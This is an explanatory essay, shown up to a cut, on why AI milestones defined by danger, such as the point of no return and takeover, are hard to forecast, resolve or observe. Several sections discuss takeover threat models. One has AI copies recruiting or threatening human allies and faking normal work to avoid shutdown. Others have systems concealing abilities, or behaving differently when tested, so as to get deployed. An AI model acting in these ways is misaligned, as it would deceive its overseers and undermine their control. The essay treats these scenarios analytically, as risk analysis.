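# Why danger-defined AI milestones are hard to resolve or observe

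## What a danger-defined milestone is and what it takes to resolve one

A danger-defined milestone is a stage in the development of artificial intelligence (AI) defined by the threat it poses to human control or survival. The two most often discussed are the point of no return and the ability to disempower humanity. The point of no return is the time after which people have lost most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, whether or not anyone has yet come to harm. Disempowerment is humanity's lasting loss of control over its own future, with or without mass death. A takeover is disempowerment that AI systems cause by gaining decisive power against human wishes.

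Most AI milestones that people forecast are more ordinary, and many are test scores. FrontierMath, for example, is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. In a 2025 survey by the website AI Digest, 421 people forecast results such as the best FrontierMath score any AI system would reach by the end of that year. The best score at the start was 2%, or 24% once results for OpenAI's o3 model came in. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, a review of the survey by the research group Epoch AI, reports a median forecast of 40% and an actual result of 40.7%.

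Other milestones are economic thresholds. In August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen made a bet with the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho about very fast growth. Under the terms in their *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted US output per person is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier.

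High AI test scores and an economic boom need not arrive together. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, put the best FrontierMath score at 94% by September 2026 but saw no large effects on GDP or employment. AI could become a danger to human control before both, after both, or without either.

### Why anyone wants a date for the danger

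People working to reduce AI risk need to know how long they have, which they can't learn from a test score or a growth rate. Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, argued that they should plan around the point of no return, which he defined as the day "AI risk reducers lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk". That day may come years before AI systems hold political power, and years before well-known milestones such as world output doubling in four years or the deployment of superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do whatever a human mind can).

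Kokotajlo had career plans in mind. Suppose someone is deciding whether to spend six years training for a job in AI policy. AI systems will seize control in twelve years, but people will lose the ability to prevent it in five. The training would end a year too late to help, though someone planning around the twelve-year date would expect six years of useful work afterward. Kokotajlo quotes the philosopher Toby Ord making the same point, that what matters is when people can still act, which may be long before the event itself.

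Planners would also like to know when AI systems will be able to disempower humanity, because safeguards against a takeover have to be in place before then. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, decided not to forecast this directly, partly because it is unclear what would count as a takeover. Cotra instead chose a nearby milestone, a self-sufficient AI population. This means AI systems that, with the chips, power plants and robots behind them, could go on copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. AI systems that killed everyone before reaching that stage would also destroy themselves.

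The substitute milestone is easier to define and is connected to the danger, but it isn't the same thing. Cotra grants that AI systems might take over while they still depend on people for physical work, in which case the takeover would come before the substitute milestone. Cotra also expects an ambiguous period in which people still do a few jobs and nobody can say how replaceable they are.

### How a forecasting question works

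A forecasting question is a question about the future together with its resolution criteria, the written rules that determine which events make the answer yes or no. People usually post them on a forecasting platform, a site where many users make forecasts and receive a score or money depending on what happens. On a prediction market, forecasters buy and sell shares in an outcome. On Metaculus, one of the best-known platforms, they state a probability, and the site publishes a median of all forecasts that gives recent ones more weight.

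Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract. If two people read the criteria carefully and interpret them differently, one of them will get a bad score through no fault of their own. The published median also becomes less useful because it mixes answers to two different questions. The site's example of a bad question is "When will the United States collapse?" It suggests asking instead what score the country will get in the *Freedom in the World* report for 2050. That is a much better question to put to a crowd, but it is much narrower than the question of collapse.

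Metaculus administrators resolve the question. A yes-or-no question can end as Yes, No, Ambiguous or Annulled. "Ambiguous" is for cases where nobody can establish what happened. "Annulled" is for cases where the facts are clear but the wording failed to cover them, or where an assumption behind the question turned out false. Metaculus doesn't score questions that end in either of these ways. It also warns against questions with no clear route to a No, because the only realistic outcomes are then Yes and Annulled, which gives forecasters a reason to lean towards Yes whatever they believe. For a few unusually important questions, it names a resolution council, a person or group whose judgement settles the matter, but this doesn't give the council any way of finding out what happened.

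A question can also go unresolved because a company stops publishing the rating it depends on. AI Digest's survey included a question on whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger from AI persuasion from medium to high. The median forecast was 40%. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework it used for these ratings, so the question ended without an answer, even though AI had not become any less persuasive.

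The growth bet is a good example of how much work it takes to avoid this problem, even for a single ratio that a government publishes every quarter. The parties named the exact data series from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. They measured growth from the previous peak, so that a rebound from a deep recession would not count. They agreed to count only humans in the population, in case official statistics ever include AI systems. If the result is between 14.5% and 15.5%, they will wait for the bureau's third estimate. Later revisions do not reopen the bet, and an arbiter will settle any dispute.

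### What a score rewards

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The obvious rule, which scores forecasters by the probability they gave to what happened, encourages exaggeration. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of rolling a fair die, where a forecaster knows that the chance of a six is about 17%. Under the obvious rule, an honest forecast of 17% scores 0.72 on average, while a forecast of 5% scores 0.80.

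Under a *proper* scoring rule, forecasters get their best average score only by reporting what they actually believe. Metaculus builds its scores on one such rule, the log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. With the die, honesty now averages −0.45 and the 5% forecast −0.54. To make the numbers friendlier, Metaculus rescales them so that a forecast of 50% earns 0 and a perfect one earns 100. For a yes-or-no question that comes to

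score = 100 × (1 + log₂ *p*),

where *p* is the probability on the actual outcome. Take someone who believes that an event has an 80% chance. Forecasting 80% earns +68 if it happens and −132 if it doesn't, for an expected score of 0.8 × 68 − 0.2 × 132, or about +28. Forecasting 90% brings the expectation down to +21, and 99% brings it down to −34.

MacAskill's side of the growth bet staked $60,000 against $240,000 that explosive growth would happen. At those odds, the bet breaks even for someone who puts the chance of explosive growth at 20%, so anyone who thinks it more likely than that should prefer MacAskill's side.

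A good score requires more than honesty. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, a seminar on the forecasting tournaments he helped run for the US intelligence agencies, Philip Tetlock (2015) distinguished calibration from discrimination. Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. They discriminate well if they give much higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't. Someone who only ever says 40% or 60% can be perfectly calibrated but discriminates poorly, so their forecasts are of little use.

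Both skills show up only over many questions, and Metaculus says that you can learn very little from the score on a single one. This is a serious problem for danger-defined milestones, since humanity can permanently lose control of its future at most once. Low probabilities make the problem worse. Suppose that one forecaster gives a takeover by 2030 a 1% chance and another gives it 0.1%. If no takeover happens, their log scores are about −0.010 and −0.001, a difference of less than 0.01 even though their probabilities differ by a factor of ten. If a takeover does happen, the large penalty comes too late for anyone to learn from it.

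### Precise, resolvable, observable, relevant

When people complain that a milestone is vague or unmeasurable, they may have any of four different problems in mind.

A milestone is **precise** if its wording settles which possible futures count. Forecasters sometimes check this by imagining a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the future but has no judgement. If the clairvoyant would have to ask what you meant, the wording isn't precise enough. In another Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra says precision matters more as the milestone gets closer, because for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast.

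A milestone is **resolvable** if someone can settle the question by the written rules, at a known time and with reasonable effort and expense. A precise definition doesn't guarantee this. Cotra defines "full automation" of AI research as the point at which the leading company could fire its whole technical staff and its technical progress would slow by less than 25%. Cotra admits that the wording could be tighter, but it does set a numerical threshold. The experiment that would settle the question is easy to describe, but no company is going to run it.

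A milestone is **observable** if people can recognise that it is being passed at the time, early enough to act. The growth bet is resolvable but only weakly observable, because growth has to build up for a year or more before a quarter can qualify, and the statistics come out after that. The figure for the last quarter of 2033 should appear in early 2034. If MacAskill wins, Moll will send $40,000 to a charity that works on AI safety or a related cause, but if Kokotajlo is right about how early the point of no return may fall, the money could arrive too late to do much good.

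A milestone is **relevant** if knowing about it would change what somebody does. Test scores are weak by this standard. RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, is meant to track how far AI can automate AI research, but Epoch AI cautions that its tasks are much tidier than real research and that a high score does not mean AI can do the job. Tetlock found that forecasting questions tend to lose relevance as they gain rigour.

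| Milestone | Precise | Resolvable | Observable in time | Relevant to reducing AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system scores 90% on FrontierMath | Yes | Yes | Yes, if someone runs the test and publishes | Weakly |
| US output per person rises 15% above its earlier peak | Yes | Yes | Late | Partly |
| AI research slows by less than 25% without human staff | Mostly | No | Doubtful | Yes |
| AI becomes able to disempower humanity | Partly | Not directly | Doubtful | Yes |
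| The point of no return passes | No: whose ability, and how much of it? | No | Perhaps only in hindsight | Yes, by definition |

These entries are judgements, and some are generous. The condition on the FrontierMath row matters, for instance. The RE-Bench result in AI Digest's survey came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks rival models could plausibly have scored higher if anyone had tested them. The last column depends on who is deciding. A company that sells mathematics software may care a lot about FrontierMath and not at all about the fourth row.

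The lower rows pose different problems for different people. An official may need to establish whether an AI system already has a dangerous ability that it has never used. A question writer has to define "disempowerment" so that strangers will read it the same way, and whoever runs the tournament has to score the answers even if the outcome never becomes known. A funder who wants some warning will need proxies, which are measurable things to watch in place of the milestone. Each of them will have to decide how much of the original worry to give up to get a question that somebody can answer.

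## Establishing an ability that no AI system has used

Whether AI could disempower humanity depends on what would happen if AI systems tried. Nobody has seen them try, but that doesn't settle the question, because people have many abilities they never use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* gives the example of a sentence that a speaker could say but never does. Aristotle criticised the Megarians, a rival school, for thinking that a builder can build only while building. Arguing that AI can't take over because it never has makes the same mistake.

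### What "able" means

According to a traditional theory, the conditional analysis, someone has an ability to do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. Philosophers have objected to both halves of this. A good golfer who tries and misses an easy putt surely had the ability to make it, so one failure can't prove that an ability is missing. Keith Lehrer imagined someone so averse to red sweets that they could never choose to take one. The conditional analysis counts this person as able to take a sweet because they would take one if they chose to, but most people wouldn't.

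An AI model that has learned to refuse every harmful request is a bit like Lehrer's sweet-hater. Saying that it "can't" help with an attack is normal in everyday speech but misleading for safety purposes, because someone who steals the model may be able to train the aversion away. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) makes a more useful distinction for language models between *latent* capabilities, which different prompts or adjustments to the model's internal activity can bring out, and *absent* capabilities, which the model would need more training to acquire.

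A poor test result is compatible with either. A single failed item may not even reflect the model's skill. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) points out that the cause could be a random slip, ambiguous wording or software that misreads the answer. Both papers therefore define a capability by consistent performance over many similar tasks. This definition works well for arithmetic but badly for takeover, where one success is enough. An AI system that would succeed in one attempt out of twenty is not "able" to take over by this standard, but nobody would call it safe. Anyone making a claim about this ability has to say how likely success would need to be.

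### The ability depends on the defenders

A trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet has what philosophers call the general ability to serve, but not the specific ability, which also requires the equipment and the opportunity. An AI system could likewise have all the skills for a takeover but no access to the money, machines or networks it would need. Unlike a serve, a takeover also has to overcome an opponent. An AI system could therefore become able to take over without improving if its opponents became weaker, just as a tennis player could become able to beat the world champion if the champion broke an arm.

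*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) builds this dependence into its definition of *prepotent* AI. An AI technology is prepotent if deploying it would transform the Earth in a way that is "at least as impactful as humanity" and "unstoppable to humanity". The first condition requires a change at least as large as everything people have done to the planet so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions. The second means that no group of people alive at the time could stop or reverse the change, even if they all suddenly agreed to.

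The clause about agreement makes the definition hard to meet. Real people rarely agree, so AI could disempower humanity even if a perfectly united humanity could have stopped it. The definition also doesn't require an AI to try to disempower anyone. It concerns what deployment would bring about, so it covers systems with no goals. Read literally, though, it excludes a system that could overpower everyone but never would. An official worried about theft or sabotage would want to include that system.

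Critch and Krueger allow that a technology may become prepotent only after its release, and they treat the moment it does so as the deployment of a prepotent system. They also describe how a system could become unsurvivable for humanity without any change to the system itself, for instance if a war between people destroyed the resources or cooperation needed to control it. People might also gradually become physically and mentally weaker as machines took over their work. A finding that a model is safe therefore holds only under the conditions in which the model was assessed. If the developer later runs a thousand times as many copies, or connects them to factories, the finding may be wrong even though the model is identical.

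### Many systems together

Most tests cover one model at a time, but the ability may come from several systems together. In one of Critch and Krueger's scenarios, Group A runs a powerful AI system that manages an online machine learning platform. The system isn't prepotent because it lacks one key skill. Group B then publishes an algorithm that supplies the skill, and Group A's system finds and uses it. Each group could have tested its own product honestly beforehand without finding the ability.

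They also consider an economy of automated companies that mine, manufacture and trade with one another. If these companies could keep growing without any human workers or customers, people would have nothing left to bargain with. No single company would have to be dangerous, and nobody would have decided to deploy the economy as a whole.

Holden Karnofsky argued in the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems could defeat humanity through numbers alone, even if each were no cleverer than a skilled person. He used Ajeya Cotra's estimates, in which training a human-level system costs vastly more than running one. If such a system arrived around 2036, its developer could use the computing power that trained it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more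 hardware and research ways to run more copies on the hardware they had, so their numbers might soon reach billions.

Karnofsky writes that AI systems could avoid having their servers switched off by recruiting or threatening human allies who would rent property for them, or by faking the appearance of normal work on a company's own machines. He calls these scenarios speculative.

A better objection is that many companies and governments would have AI, so each one's systems would keep the others' in check. Karnofsky lists this objection and responds that having many owners doesn't help if the AI systems share goals that conflict with ours and are willing to work together. That's true, but it assumes the point in dispute, because the argument begins by supposing that, "for some weird reason", AI systems coordinate to overthrow humanity. If half of them would fight on the human side, you learn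 very little by comparing the total number of AI systems with the total number of people. Karnofsky makes a good case that a large, united population of AI systems would have the ability, but testing AI systems one by one won't show whether the ones that actually exist would be united.

### When nobody recognises the ability

Critch and Krueger use the term *unrecognised prepotence* for cases where developers release a technology without realising that it is prepotent or will become so. The technology may already be prepotent at release, but the developers never checked or got the answer wrong. It may also become prepotent later, when they have stopped monitoring it or can't interpret new information about it. In either case, they will have designed their safety measures for a weaker system, which makes it more likely that they have also misjudged whether it is safe for people.

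A system might also behave in ways that conceal its abilities. One that can plan and reason about people could learn that appearing weak gets it deployed, and that being deployed helps it achieve its objective. But abilities can also stay hidden without the system planning it. Suppose a company tests every candidate model for dangerous abilities and discards those the test flags. Any dangerous models that remain will be ones the test fails to detect, whatever the reason. The more candidates the company tests, the more chances it has to select such a model.

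An AI system's good behaviour so far is weak evidence that it lacks a dangerous ability. In a Cold Takes post, Karnofsky compares the situation to a revolution, in which rebels mostly avoid small, doomed attacks until they see a real chance of winning. There could be some early incidents, but people can go from peace to civil war quickly once they think enough others will join them.

### Why yes and no are both hard to prove

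Proving that an AI system could take over would require seeing it succeed, which would be a catastrophe. The proof would come too late to be useful, and forecasters who had bet on the ability could not collect their winnings. Researchers can look for smaller successes, such as a model breaking into a practice computer network, but they then have to argue that these abilities would together be enough for a takeover against opponents who are fighting back.

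Even a thousand failed attempts don't prove that AI lacks the ability, because another attempt might succeed. A proof would have to rule out success with any prompt or tools, with a million copies of the system, with human accomplices, and against next year's defences as well as today's.

Some negative claims can still be justified. For example, we can tell without testing that a pocket calculator isn't dangerous. In 2020, Critch and Krueger were confident that the AI systems of the day were too limited to threaten humanity's existence, and that was reasonable. The natural way to defend such a claim is to find something that every route to takeover requires and show that the system lacks it.

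As AI systems improve, it gets harder to find an ability that they lack and would need to be dangerous. Critch and Krueger list several abilities that might each be enough alone. An AI system might outdo the world's scientists and engineers combined, copy itself and consume resources faster than civilisation could respond, or persuade nations to hand over control of what they own. They point out that a virus can kill a much cleverer organism by getting past its immune system. So showing that an AI system is a poor scientist wouldn't show that it is harmless. Someone would also have to rule out the other routes, including any that nobody has thought of.

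### What a clean test is worth

Since proof isn't available in either direction, an official has to work with probabilities. Suppose the official starts with a 10% chance that a new system has the ability. A test misses the ability 30% of the time when it is present, and correctly clears a harmless system 95% of the time. The system passes. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, the chance that it has the ability is now

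(0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.030 / 0.885 ≈ 3.4%.

Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 such systems have the ability and the other 900 are harmless. The test clears 30 of the dangerous systems and 855 of the harmless ones. Passing therefore lowers the chance that a system is dangerous from 10% to about 3.4% (30 out of 885), which is still an enormous risk if humanity's whole future is at stake. An alarm wouldn't be conclusive either. The test would raise one for 70 dangerous systems and 45 harmless ones, so a system that triggers an alarm has about a 61% chance of having the ability.

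The answer also depends heavily on the starting probability. If the official had begun at 50%, a clean result would have lowered the probability only to 24%. The philosopher Teruji Thomas gives a medical example in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). Even if a test misses a disease less than 1% of the time, a doctor who was almost certain that the patient had it may remain fairly confident after a negative result.

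How much it helps to run the test again depends on why the dangerous systems passed. If the misses are independent, like coin tosses, only 9 of the 30 dangerous systems pass a second time, and the probability that a passing system is dangerous drops to 1.1%. But if all 30 passed because they behave differently whenever they detect a test, or because the test never gives them the tools an attack would need, all 30 pass again. About 43 of the 855 harmless systems set off a false alarm, so 30 of the roughly 842 systems that pass both times are dangerous. That is 3.6%, slightly higher than after one test. A second test helps much more if it has different blind spots.

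This example is optimistic in assuming that anyone knows the 30% figure. Doctors can measure how often a test misses a disease by trying it on patients whose illness they have confirmed by other means. Researchers have no comparable set of AI systems known to be able to disempower humanity. They can measure how often a test misses a milder ability, but they then have to guess whether the same figure holds for this one.

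### What survival can tell us

Another piece of evidence is that humanity is still here. Some researchers have argued that this is weaker evidence than it seems, because survivors can only look back on a history without a fatal catastrophe. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued that people who rely on past frequencies will systematically underestimate the probability of catastrophes that leave no observers, such as the largest asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions.

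An earlier paper, by Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, shows how the argument works. Let *P* be the chance of a catastrophe in some past period and *Q* the chance that observers survive it. Given that there are observers today, the chance that the catastrophe happened is

*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*).

If *P* = 0.5 and *Q* = 0.1, then out of 100 planets, 50 have no catastrophe. The other 50 have one, and observers survive on 5 of them. Only 5 of the 55 planets with observers therefore have a catastrophe in their past, or about 9%, when the true chance was 50%. The record is too low by a factor of 5.5, and this factor grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero. Tegmark and Bostrom tried to avoid this problem in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* by using the times at which habitable planets form instead of Earth's own record of survival.

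Thomas thinks there was no problem to get around. Survivors tend to have had unusually quiet histories, which is a reason to raise the estimate of how often catastrophes happen. But a long survival is also much more likely if catastrophes are rare, which is a reason to lower it. With Ćirković's numbers, the chance of surviving ten periods in a row is about 0.25% if the true rate of catastrophes is 50%, and about 43% if it is one in eleven. Thomas shows that the two effects cancel out in a long record, so the observed frequency is a good guide to the true rate.

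Thomas illustrates this with an imaginary Martian who would have existed whatever happened on Earth. The Martian studies Earth's history, sees a long run without a fatal eruption and concludes that such eruptions are rare. A person on Earth has essentially the same evidence and should draw the same conclusion. The evidence is just as strong even though the person could not have seen anything else. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post, also defends the simple estimate, though its author admits that many smart people accept the shadow argument and that there is a high chance the post misses something.

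Thomas's argument seems stronger, but it offers little reassurance about AI because the record is so short. If AI posed a 10% risk of takeover every year, the chance of getting through four years unharmed would still be about 66%. Even at 50% a year, it would be one in sixteen. The cancellation also assumes that the risk is the same in every period. That is roughly true of volcanoes, but each year's AI systems are more capable than the last, so safe years with weaker systems are poor evidence about the year ahead.

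## Dating a point of no return

The point of no return may come before AI can disempower humanity, while AI systems are still too weak or too closely confined to attempt a takeover.

### Too late, with no AI in charge

In one of Kokotajlo's three examples, a company has built a superhuman AI agent but still keeps it isolated from the outside world. Nobody knows how to align such an agent, meaning how to give it the goals its makers intend, and rivals are about to build and release their own. It is too late to convince them of the danger, and only another unaligned agent could oppose theirs. Conquest by unaligned AI might take years, but nobody can prevent it any more.

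In another example, which does not require superhuman AI, many weak, specialised systems are at work throughout the economy, and their abilities are improving much faster than the methods for making them safe. They earn so much money that political opposition defeats any proposal to slow development or keep AI out of positions of power. A movement for such limits would have had an easier time if it had started earlier.

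Kokotajlo also imagines AI that is good at persuasion but little else. The factions with the most money and data get the best persuasion tools, and public debate becomes so tribal that no government or AI project will take AI risk seriously. The people working on that risk might also fall out or get worse at working out what is true.

An observer would have trouble dating any of these. Only a few employees may know about the isolated agent, and even they may not know how far their rivals have got. The economy's dependence on AI grows in public, but through thousands of ordinary purchases. Persuasion tools damage the judgement people would need in order to notice the problem.

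In the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord argues for caring about the earlier date. If an asteroid is heading for Earth, the time that matters is the last moment when someone could launch a deflection mission or start storing food early enough to store what is needed. Ord counts that moment as the existential catastrophe, when humanity loses its long-term potential, even if the asteroid hits years later.

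The deadline depends on what people can do. Ord learned that none of the proposed deflection methods would work on an asteroid big enough to threaten extinction, because a 10-kilometre asteroid has a thousand times the mass of a 1-kilometre one. No launch date is early enough for today's methods to deflect an asteroid that size, but people would still have a deadline for starting to store food.

### Putting numbers on lost ability

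Kokotajlo first defined the point of no return as losing the ability to "significantly" reduce AI risk. In a later post, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, he wrote of losing "most" of it. Neither wording gives a date until someone decides how to measure the ability and how much of it has to go. As an illustration, let

*A*(*t*) = (risk if nobody does anything more after time *t*) − (risk under the best policy still feasible at *t*).

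*A*(*t*) is the amount of risk that people can still remove at time *t*. The point of no return is the first time *A*(*t*) falls below a chosen fraction of its starting value.

Suppose that *A* is 20 percentage points in the first year, then 15, 8 and 4. With a 50% cut-off, the threshold is 10 points and the point of no return comes in the third year. With a 25% cut-off, the threshold is 5 points and the point of no return comes in the fourth year. Two forecasters who agree about every fact could therefore give different dates because they use different cut-offs.

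The starting year matters too. If *A* had been 40 points the year before and someone counted from there, half the starting value would be 20 points, and the point of no return would move to the second year. Kokotajlo accepts that people may have begun losing control gradually years ago, so there is no obvious place to start counting. For someone making plans, today is probably the best choice. The date also depends on whose policies count as feasible. A government that can shut down data centres has more options than a dozen researchers do, so it may still have years left to act when the researchers have none.

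A small *A* doesn't always mean the situation is hopeless. If the risk is 60% and the best policy would reduce it to 56%, *A* is 4 points and the situation is nearly hopeless. But *A* is also 4 points if the risk is already as low as 5% and the best policy would reduce it to 1%. A usable definition would also have to require that the remaining risk be high.

*A* can also go back up, for instance if someone finds a better way to align AI. If *A* were 20, 15, 8 and 12 in successive years, people would pass a "point of no return" in the third year and return in the fourth. Requiring *A* to stay low would fix this, but then nobody could confirm the date until they knew what happened afterwards.

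*The point of no return for climate action*, by Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues, calculates the last year in which governments could start acting and still have a 67% chance of keeping warming below 2°C in 2100. That year is 2035 if the share of renewable energy then rises by 2% a year, and 2045 if it rises by 5% a year. Removing a lot of carbon dioxide late in the century moves the 2035 date to 2042. For a 95% chance with a 2% rise, governments needed to start by 2022. The researchers estimate that their dates are uncertain by a few years at most, so they depend much more on the choice of policy and acceptable risk than on uncertainty in the calculation.

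They could do this because they had a model of carbon dioxide and temperature that they could rerun with different starting years. Nobody has a comparable model of AI and the politics around it. Even for the climate, a point of no return is easier to date for a temperature target than for an irreversible physical change such as the loss of an ice sheet. *Target atmospheric CO2* (2008) calls physical points of no return "inherently difficult to define" because the dynamics are nonlinear.

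### Two histories for every value

To measure *A* for a single year, you would have to compare a history in which people take no further action with one in which they adopt the best policy. At most one of these can happen, and probably neither will, since governments tend to act but seldom choose the best policy. Tetlock calls such missing histories "the elusive control groups in policy debates".

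People can still make estimates. Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe this century, from all causes, at one in three if humanity mostly keeps ignoring the danger, and thought a really good effort could remove nearly all of it. That makes *A* about 33 points. His headline estimate was one in six, because he expected people to make some effort but not the best possible one. Ord describes these numbers as subjective and admits that "business as usual" is hard to define, since it could mean that today's trends level off or that they continue.

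As with any forecast of a one-off event, the outcome wouldn't show whether Ord's estimates were right.

### What hindsight leaves open

Suppose the story of the isolated agent ends in disaster and some people survive to study it. Historians who blamed different decisions would date the point of no return differently. One might blame the company for building the agent, another the rivals for refusing to wait, and a third a legislature that rejected a licensing law five years earlier.

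Archives would help with part of this. *Predicting The Past* (2026) discusses retrodiction, predicting what the evidence about the past would show if more of it became available. Forecasters could retrodict whether the company had offered to pause, and the minutes of a meeting might later confirm their answer. Documents might also show what the rivals intended at the time, but not whether they would have kept the bargain.

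The end of the Soviet Union led to a dispute like this. In *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock recalls that nobody had expected reforms as radical as Gorbachev's, yet afterwards nearly everybody felt that they had been right in some way. Conservatives held that the United States had driven the Soviets to change, while liberals held that the Soviet economy was crumbling and change would have come anyway. Both sides knew the outcome but still disagreed about whether American policy had been decisive.

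*Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses* (Tetlock, 1998) gives more evidence of this habit. Experts on world politics tended to reject the idea that history had nearly gone another way when it threatened their preferred theory, but welcomed it when it let them say they had been almost right. I-told-you-so arguments about an AI disaster would probably follow the same pattern.

A good outcome could be even harder to interpret. Wiblin and colleagues mention a US airman's claim that, during a false nuclear alarm in 1962, two men received orders to run through a tunnel to another launch site and shoot a lieutenant there if he kept refusing to abort his missile launch. No missile was launched, but if the story is true, the world may have been minutes from nuclear war, or another safeguard may have been about to stop the launch. If AI turns out well, people will similarly disagree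 about how close it came to disaster, especially because a warning can prevent the event it predicts.

### The European conquests

Kokotajlo uses European colonialism as a historical example of an early point of no return. He argues that by 1700 it was fairly clear who would dominate the world. European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, dominated the oceans, and had ports and forts along the coasts of Africa and Asia. Yet world output still seemed to be on the path it had followed since antiquity. The Industrial Revolution began around 1760, and growth didn't pick up much until about 1850, so someone in 1700 who was watching for an economic boom as a sign of danger would have seen it about 150 years too late.

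Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on this analogy. He calls it far from perfect, says that other cases may fit better, and isn't sure what in the colonial period would correspond to a failure to align AI. He also hedges on the date, saying that changing course would at least have been a lot harder in 1700 than in 1000 or 1500. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objected to the precedent, and Kokotajlo says he takes the objection seriously. Christiano still expected growth to speed up before the point of no return, partly because companies will be able to develop AI products much faster than they developed earlier inventions.

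The date of 1700 is also open to challenge, because the Mughal Empire still ruled most of India then and the British conquest of Bengal didn't begin until 1757. A historian could reasonably put India's point of no return decades later than Mexico's. The example is good evidence that power can change hands before the economy takes off, but it doesn't help much with dating the point of no return.

### Early-warning statistics

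Some ecologists and climate scientists try to detect an approaching tipping point from measurements alone. At a tipping point, a small change in conditions abruptly pushes a system from one stable state into another, and the shift is hard to reverse. As they approach a tipping point, some systems recover more and more slowly from small disturbances, a pattern called critical slowing down.

A simple model shows what they look for. Suppose that each day a system keeps a fraction φ of yesterday's deviation from normal and also receives a random shock with variance σ². The correlation between one day's reading and the next is then φ, and the variance of the readings is

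σ² / (1 − φ²).

When φ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the system recovers much more slowly and the variance rises from about 1.3σ² to about 5.3σ². Slower recovery makes the readings vary more widely and makes each one more like the last. Researchers can look for both changes without knowing what is causing them.

Early warning signals can work for machines, as van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025) found in *Early warning signals for loss of control*. They flew a small four-rotor drone 247 times, sometimes with damaged propeller blades. "Loss of control" here just means that the drone becomes unstable and flies off. The correlation between successive rotor-speed readings rose with the damage, even while the drone seemed to be flying normally. The correlation was higher than in an undamaged drone about 59% of the time with 10% of a blade damaged, and about 76% of the time with 15% damaged.

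The results for honeybees are much worse. In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) analysed temperatures from five hives that collapsed after a mite infestation and five that didn't. Given one hive of each kind, the trend in variance would identify the collapsing hive 53% of the time at best, and the trend in correlation only 48%, no better than a coin toss. A fall in average temperature would identify it 66% of the time, though ten hives are too few to trust any of these figures much. In computer simulations, the warning signs took about 1,600 days to become statistically significant, and a single year of data gave no reliable signal.

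The method needs a variable that tracks the system's health, frequent readings over a long period, and a normal state to compare them with. The cause of the change also has to act slowly compared with the system's recovery. *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points* (Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues, 2025) points out that these statistics can't predict tipping caused by a random shock or by conditions changing too fast. The statistics can also give false alarms. In a model of an Atlantic ocean current, the signals rose significantly before a tipping point, but also before a smooth, reversible change. Even a correct alarm doesn't show how far away the threshold is, and in complex systems the signals may appear only very close to it, according to *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026).

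Almost none of the data needed to date a point of no return exists for AI. Researchers have no agreed measure of people's ability to reduce AI risk, let alone a daily one. They also lack a stable period to use as a baseline, because AI systems keep changing, and the record of capable general-purpose systems is only a few years long. Using reports of AI incidents instead could mislead them. Rietkerk and colleagues show that variance can rise simply because later years have more data points, and a growing habit of reporting incidents could have the same effect.

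Kokotajlo's isolated agent is a poor fit for the theory because a rival's release of its own agent would be a sudden shock. Economic dependence on AI is a better candidate because it could build up through feedback, with AI profits paying for lobbying that protects those profits. Someone could track how long people take to correct harmful uses of AI, in case corrections get slower as the threshold approaches, but they would still have to know how slow is too slow. Researchers could find the drone's limit by damaging its blades until it lost control, which happened consistently at around 30% damage, but finding humanity's limit that way would mean passing it, when a warning would no longer help.

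## Writing resolution criteria for takeover and disempowerment

Forecasters can estimate the chance that people will lose control of AI, even though nobody can measure how close we are to that point. Someone first has to write a question with explicit resolution criteria, and those criteria usually leave out some of the outcomes people worry about.

### From "AI takes over" to a written rule

Terraform and Goldhaber's *AI Forecasting Infrastructure*, a series of posts on tools for forecasting AI, describes several faults to look for in a draft question such as "Will AI take over the world by 2100?"

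One problem is *ambiguity*. "Take over" can mean armed robots to one forecaster and governments that follow AI advice on everything to another. Even ordinary words can be ambiguous. In 2016, Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris bet on whether a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly from cultured animal products for under $100 by the end of 2021. According to Gil (2021), *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, it became unclear what "regularly", "sells" and "restaurant" meant. An arbiter settled the bet without being certain of the answer.

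The writer's next attempt is "Yes if AI systems control most of the world's governments by 2100." This is clearer but *underspecified*, meaning the rules don't cover some possible outcomes. They don't settle whether the question resolves Yes if AI systems seize most governments in 2060 and lose them a year later, or if ministers keep their jobs but sign whatever an AI system drafts.

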